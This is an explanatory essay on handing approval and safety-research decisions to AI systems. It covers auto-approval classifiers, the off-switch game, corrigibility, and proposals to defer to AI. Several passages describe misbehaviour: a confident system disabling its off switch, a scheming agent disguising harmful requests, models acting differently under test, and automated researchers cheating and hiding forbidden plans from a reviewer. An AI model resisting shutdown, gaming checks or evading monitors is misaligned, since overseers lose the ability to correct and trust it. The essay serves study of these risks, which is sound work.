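Even when a developer has learned to follow a coding agent's judgement in most disagreements, the agent still needs her approval to merge a change, because being right more often than she is does not give it the authority to decide. The babysitter who painted the nursery purple might have had excellent taste in colours, but the parents had not left that decision to him. AI companies have nonetheless begun to let AI systems make some approval decisions, partly because people were making them badly.

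### Models that approve the actions of models

Until recently, coding agents usually stopped to ask a person before running a command that could do damage. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 per cent of such requests.

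In auto mode, which became the default for many subscribers in August 2026, a classifier examines the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

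To compare the two arrangements, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. Partway through each session, the tester saw a request for a clearly dangerous command.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the commands, and the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. Keeping the testers as a second check would have stopped only six more commands, about 5 per cent of those auto mode missed. That is well below the testers' overall rate, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 per cent early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

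The testers were not working on their own code, and developers may be more careful when their own work is at risk. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

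OpenAI has a similar system for its agent Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no permission. For the other 720, it had to ask a second agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

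OpenAI found that the reviewer approved about 99 per cent of requests that users had approved. This shows mainly that it seldom gets in the way, since users approve nearly everything and a reviewer that approved every request would also score highly. Its refusals are more informative. In artificial test cases where an overeager agent tried to transfer data, weaken security or do something irreversible, the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of the time.

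Trębacz and colleagues separate the two jobs because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat a request for approval as one more obstacle. The separation also avoids the most direct form of self-attribution bias. But the reviewer is still a model from the same company, and it judges only the requests that reach it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and should not count as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox.

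In both products, people still set the outer limits. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer may approve low-risk actions by itself, but may approve high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. Within those limits, the product as a whole now decides which of its own actions a person needs to see.

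Companies also use their models to judge how much responsibility the models already have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It noted that its own models had made the ratings. Outsiders have to rely on Claude's estimate of its own role unless Anthropic has people rate a sample of the same work and publishes the comparison.

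### The off-switch game

An AI system that can ask for approval might also be able to act without it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system that aims to do what is best for a person would leave her able to stop it. In the game, the system can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the system off.

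Suppose the action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching the system off is worth 0. The overseer can usually tell which value is correct, but the system lacks that information.

Act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Ask an overseer who is always right: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Ask an overseer who errs 10 per cent of the time: 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8

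Asking is better even when the overseer makes mistakes, because she stops most of the bad actions. When she presses the switch, that gives the system evidence that the action was probably bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that Good's theorem about free evidence rests on the same reasoning.

Now suppose the system is certain that the action is good. Acting is worth 10, but asking the overseer is worth only 9, because she stops a good action one time in ten. The system therefore has no reason to ask and has a reason to disable the switch. Confidence in the action and a low enough opinion of the overseer are sufficient for this result, even without an instinct for survival.

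Complete certainty is not necessary either. Let p be the system's probability that the action is good, q the overseer's error rate, G the gain from a good action and L the loss from a bad one. Asking is better than acting at once when the bad actions she would stop matter more than the good ones she would stop by mistake:

(1 − p)(1 − q)L > pqG

With the numbers above, the system stops asking once it is more than about 94.7 per cent sure (18/19). If the loss were 1,000 instead of 20, it would keep asking until it was about 99.9 per cent sure.

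Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a system whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The advantage of asking over the next best choice is:

variance × responsiveness − |mean| × chance of being overruled

The variance measures how uncertain the system is. Responsiveness is how much the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value to her. The mean is what the system expects the action to be worth, and the last term is what it would expect to lose if she overruled its best guess at random. The system has more reason to ask when it is more uncertain and when the person's decisions track what is good for her. The paper's example of a poor overseer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

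Designers cannot solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to do. The game also assumes that the overseer is the system's only source of information. If there were another, the system might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, the system will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

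### Being uncertain about the wrong thing

A system can be uncertain about what people want and still ignore them. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the system counts the −50 as +54.

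The faulty system accounts for its uncertainty about what the human values. But it estimates the value of the risky action as either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1, so no order from her can change its choice. The fault and the bad outcome occur together 5 per cent of the time and lower the result by 50 when they do, which reduces the average by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, her expected result is a loss whatever she orders.

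Giving her a shutdown button does not help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty version assigns a value of 0 to shutting down and a higher value to carrying on. Carey then supposes that the designers make obeying the button a fixed rule. The person with the button can now order the safe action and shut the system down if it takes the risky one, which gives her a payoff of 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, or 0.9 on average. Even this fails if the system can find a way around the button. Rewarding the system for shutting down may make it shut down even when it is working properly.

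Carey's disagreement with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is narrower than it may seem. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proved that a system that departs from a person's orders will not leave her worse off on average, provided it has the right beliefs about her preferences given the evidence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is an advantage or a flaw that such systems treat a shutdown order only as evidence. Carey does not dispute the theorems, but their conditions may not hold when the designers have made a mistake, which is when people most need an off switch. He would rather depend on one small component that people have verified than on a complete and correct description of human values, much as mathematicians depend on the small kernel of a proof assistant.

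The game shows that if an agent has misread its instructions, it may discount the objection that would have corrected it. For example, a coding agent that assumes longer login sessions are always better for customers may conclude from a developer's complaint about a month-long session only that she is being overcautious. The game does not predict what a coding agent will do, however, because nobody programs a language model with an explicit list of possible human values.

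### Accepting a correction that looks mistaken

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, relies less on the model's doubts about a particular action. Anthropic wants Claude to be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI during the current phase of development. Claude may disagree with an order to stop, but it should not use illegitimate means to resist it.

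The constitution acknowledges that a model with good values might want to continue despite an order to stop, if it was confident that the action was good for humanity. Anthropic answers that humans cannot yet verify whether a model's values and abilities are good enough to trust its judgement on such matters. A model with good values would take this into account and be unlikely to adopt a policy of undermining human control.

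The argument is about a policy, so it can hold even when the model is right about a particular case. Suppose 100 models are each certain that an action is good, and 90 of them are correct. Each good action adds 10 to the total, and each bad one subtracts 20. If all the models act, the total is 90 × 10 − 10 × 20 = 700. If they all ask an overseer who errs 10 per cent of the time, she allows 81 of the good actions and 1 of the bad ones, for a total of 810 − 20 = 790. Each model, being certain, expects to lose 1 by asking, but people who cannot tell which models are correct do better if all of them ask.

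With these numbers, the policy does more good than harm if more than one in 19 confident models is mistaken. If a bad action causes a loss of 1,000, the policy breaks even at one in 901. If people could identify the 90 reliable models, they could let those act and supervise only the others, so the case for having every model defer weakens as verification improves.

The argument can persuade only a model that already cares about what happens to people, and a model could learn to recite it without being guided by it. Anthropic therefore has to rely on training to make Claude accept oversight, and then use the same imperfect methods as for any other trait to check whether the training worked.

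### The case for handing over safety research

The authority discussed so far has been over single actions. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt considers giving AI systems almost all the work of making their successors safe, dealing with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and deciding strategy. He expects that keeping such decisions in human hands will become less and less practical as AI becomes more capable. He would much prefer more time for safety work. If developers cannot get it, he thinks full deference to AI systems is probably the best strategy left, though he does not argue for this at length.

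Others had already proposed versions of the idea. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer discusses when AI agents could safely replace human safety researchers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith examines whether people could check what such agents produce. These plans are attractive because nobody has to know in advance how to align a vastly superhuman system. Developers instead need to trust a system of roughly expert ability, which can then help them with the next one.

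Under Greenblatt's conditions, the systems must not scheme and must stay corrigible, meaning they accept correction from the people responsible for them. They also need good judgement in areas where nobody can quickly find out who was right, and must apply it faithfully to work that people cannot check. He suggests a target of matching the best human experts in safety research and strategy through the equivalent of decades of work. He would hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee.

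Greenblatt assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately. He also sets aside other problems that could make behavioural tests very misleading, including models that act differently because they notice they are being tested. Recent models often show signs of suspecting a test, so these assumptions remove a large part of the difficulty, as Greenblatt acknowledges in the case of scheming. His proposal is best read as an account of the work that would remain once these problems were dealt with.

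The first systems do not have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes they would fall within what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference", where each system is good enough to make its successor wiser and more trustworthy. They would have to rely on evidence and judgement, unlike Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, which needed a proof that its successor would be sound.

The hope depends on whether errors become more or less likely from one generation to the next. Suppose the first system has a 2 per cent chance of making a disastrous mistake about its successor, and the process runs for ten generations.

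| Chance of a disastrous mistake in each generation | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|
| Halves every time | 4% |
| Stays at 2% | 18% |
| Grows by half every time | 96% |

A company that has measured only the first system's reliability cannot tell which row it is in. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach. Given a good first handover, he tentatively estimates a chance of over 90 per cent that the systems would manage the risks with only about a month's lead. He also notes that keeping judgement and alignment in step with growing abilities might take negligible extra work or many times the effort spent on the abilities themselves.

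### Mistakes in work that nobody can check

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no system is scheming. AI systems doing the research honestly could still produce a convincing report that the next system is safe when it is not. They trace this danger to what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

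Recognising a bus in a photograph is a fuzzy task, but it is easy to supervise because people reliably agree on the answer. Deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a much more capable model is hard to supervise, because researchers cannot safely release the model where it could do serious harm and see what happens. They have to measure something else and judge how relevant it is.

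They also have to combine many such judgements. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its next model is scheming. It then receives ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise from 4 to 1 to 4,096 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02 per cent.

But the ten papers may all rest on the same theory of how models behave. If the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this theory is wrong, and that the papers are no evidence if it is, the probability of scheming is about 2 per cent (0.1 × 20%), roughly 80 times the earlier estimate. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would not reduce it further. Agents can quickly produce that many papers, and Bowkis and colleagues worry that the connections between them will be hard to spot.

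Human research also contains errors and shared assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues think those in research by AI agents will often be harder to find. Training rewards the agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Some arguments may eventually be too difficult for any human to follow.

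Scientists usually recover from bad judgement because later results expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give up the idea. A company that wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for this work. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but they could confirm that it had only if they were able to judge the harder task. They could also break a hard question into easier ones, for instance by having two agents debate it. Some of those questions would still require difficult judgements, and existing methods do not cover how to combine answers that share assumptions.

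Greenblatt agrees that the important work is hard to check, but he thinks systems about as good as human experts would probably be good enough, since they could do far more work and improve as they went. If a company has only a few months, their work should be compared with what hurried people would produce in that time, which might be worse. But he also says developers should hand over only when their best estimate is that this is better than the alternatives, and Bowkis and colleagues give strong reasons to think this estimate could be badly wrong.

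### What automated researchers have done

In August 2026 an experiment showed how well AI agents can do safety research when the results are easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small language models, including flattery, deception and giving in to harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

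1. An agent read earlier research and proposed a training method.
2. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test questions as training data.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again.

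For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best methods beat the best human ones. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

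The check on general abilities was also fairly loose. All ten winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions, and for five of the faults the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. These drops passed the check because it had too few test questions to detect losses of that size.

A further trial came closer to Greenblatt's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the model's score on an automated audit of behaviour to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The result is impressive for so little work, but it shows only that a model can improve a stronger model's score on an audit that somebody has already designed.

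A monitor built on Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but a few tried to hide from the reviewer that their plan was forbidden. None of the reported methods came from an attempt with confirmed cheating. The true rate could be higher. Claude models did the research, approved the code and looked for cheating, so correlated errors could have hidden some of it.

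Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated researchers are more dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors pass, so Chen and colleagues chose problems that benchmarks can measure. People had already decided which faults mattered, selected the benchmarks and inspected samples from each. The experiment therefore supports letting agents search for solutions when there is a good way to recognise one. It did not test whether agents can decide what to measure or whether all the evidence together shows that a new model is safe.

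### Whether people can find a mistake and undo it

Delegation does less damage when people can discover an error and reverse it. The two do not always go together, as these examples show:

| | People can undo it | People cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **People will probably notice** | A change that breaks the login page | Customer records published online |
| **People may not notice** | A login session that lasts a month | Release of a dangerous model on the strength of a flawed safety report |

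Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 10 are faulty. A fault causes a loss of 100 units if it stays in place and 5 if someone quickly finds and reverses it. If people find nine of the ten, the total loss is 145 (9 × 5 + 100). If they find only one, it is 905. If the damage is irreversible, the loss is 1,000 however many they find, although they may learn enough to prevent the next fault.

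Under full delegation, in Greenblatt's sense, people rely on the AI for everything and would be in trouble if it turned out to be seriously misaligned. Its worst mistakes belong in the bottom right of the table. Partial delegation lets people keep the decisions that risk such mistakes and delegate others. For example, AI systems could research how to train a new model while people decide whether to release it. This protects people only if they can judge the research. Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies to any release decision that depends on work nobody has been able to check.

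A company can easily revoke the authority it delegates to the automated researchers, since it can stop the run, discard the methods and keep the original model. In other cases, it may have the right to take a task back but have nobody left who can do it well. Soon after their centres introduced AI, the Polish doctors found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, and Greenblatt expects human thinking to become uncompetitive quickly once AI systems are doing most of the work. Revoking authority also requires the system to accept the decision, and in the off-switch game a sufficiently confident system would not accept being switched off.

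Handing a decision back to people does not improve it if they just click "approve". Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, although its testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw. People seem to pay more attention to some decisions than others. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for requests to run single commands. Rejecting a plan does not prove that someone has judged it well. Still, a company that wants people to keep some real authority would do better to ask them about the month-long login session before the agent writes any code.
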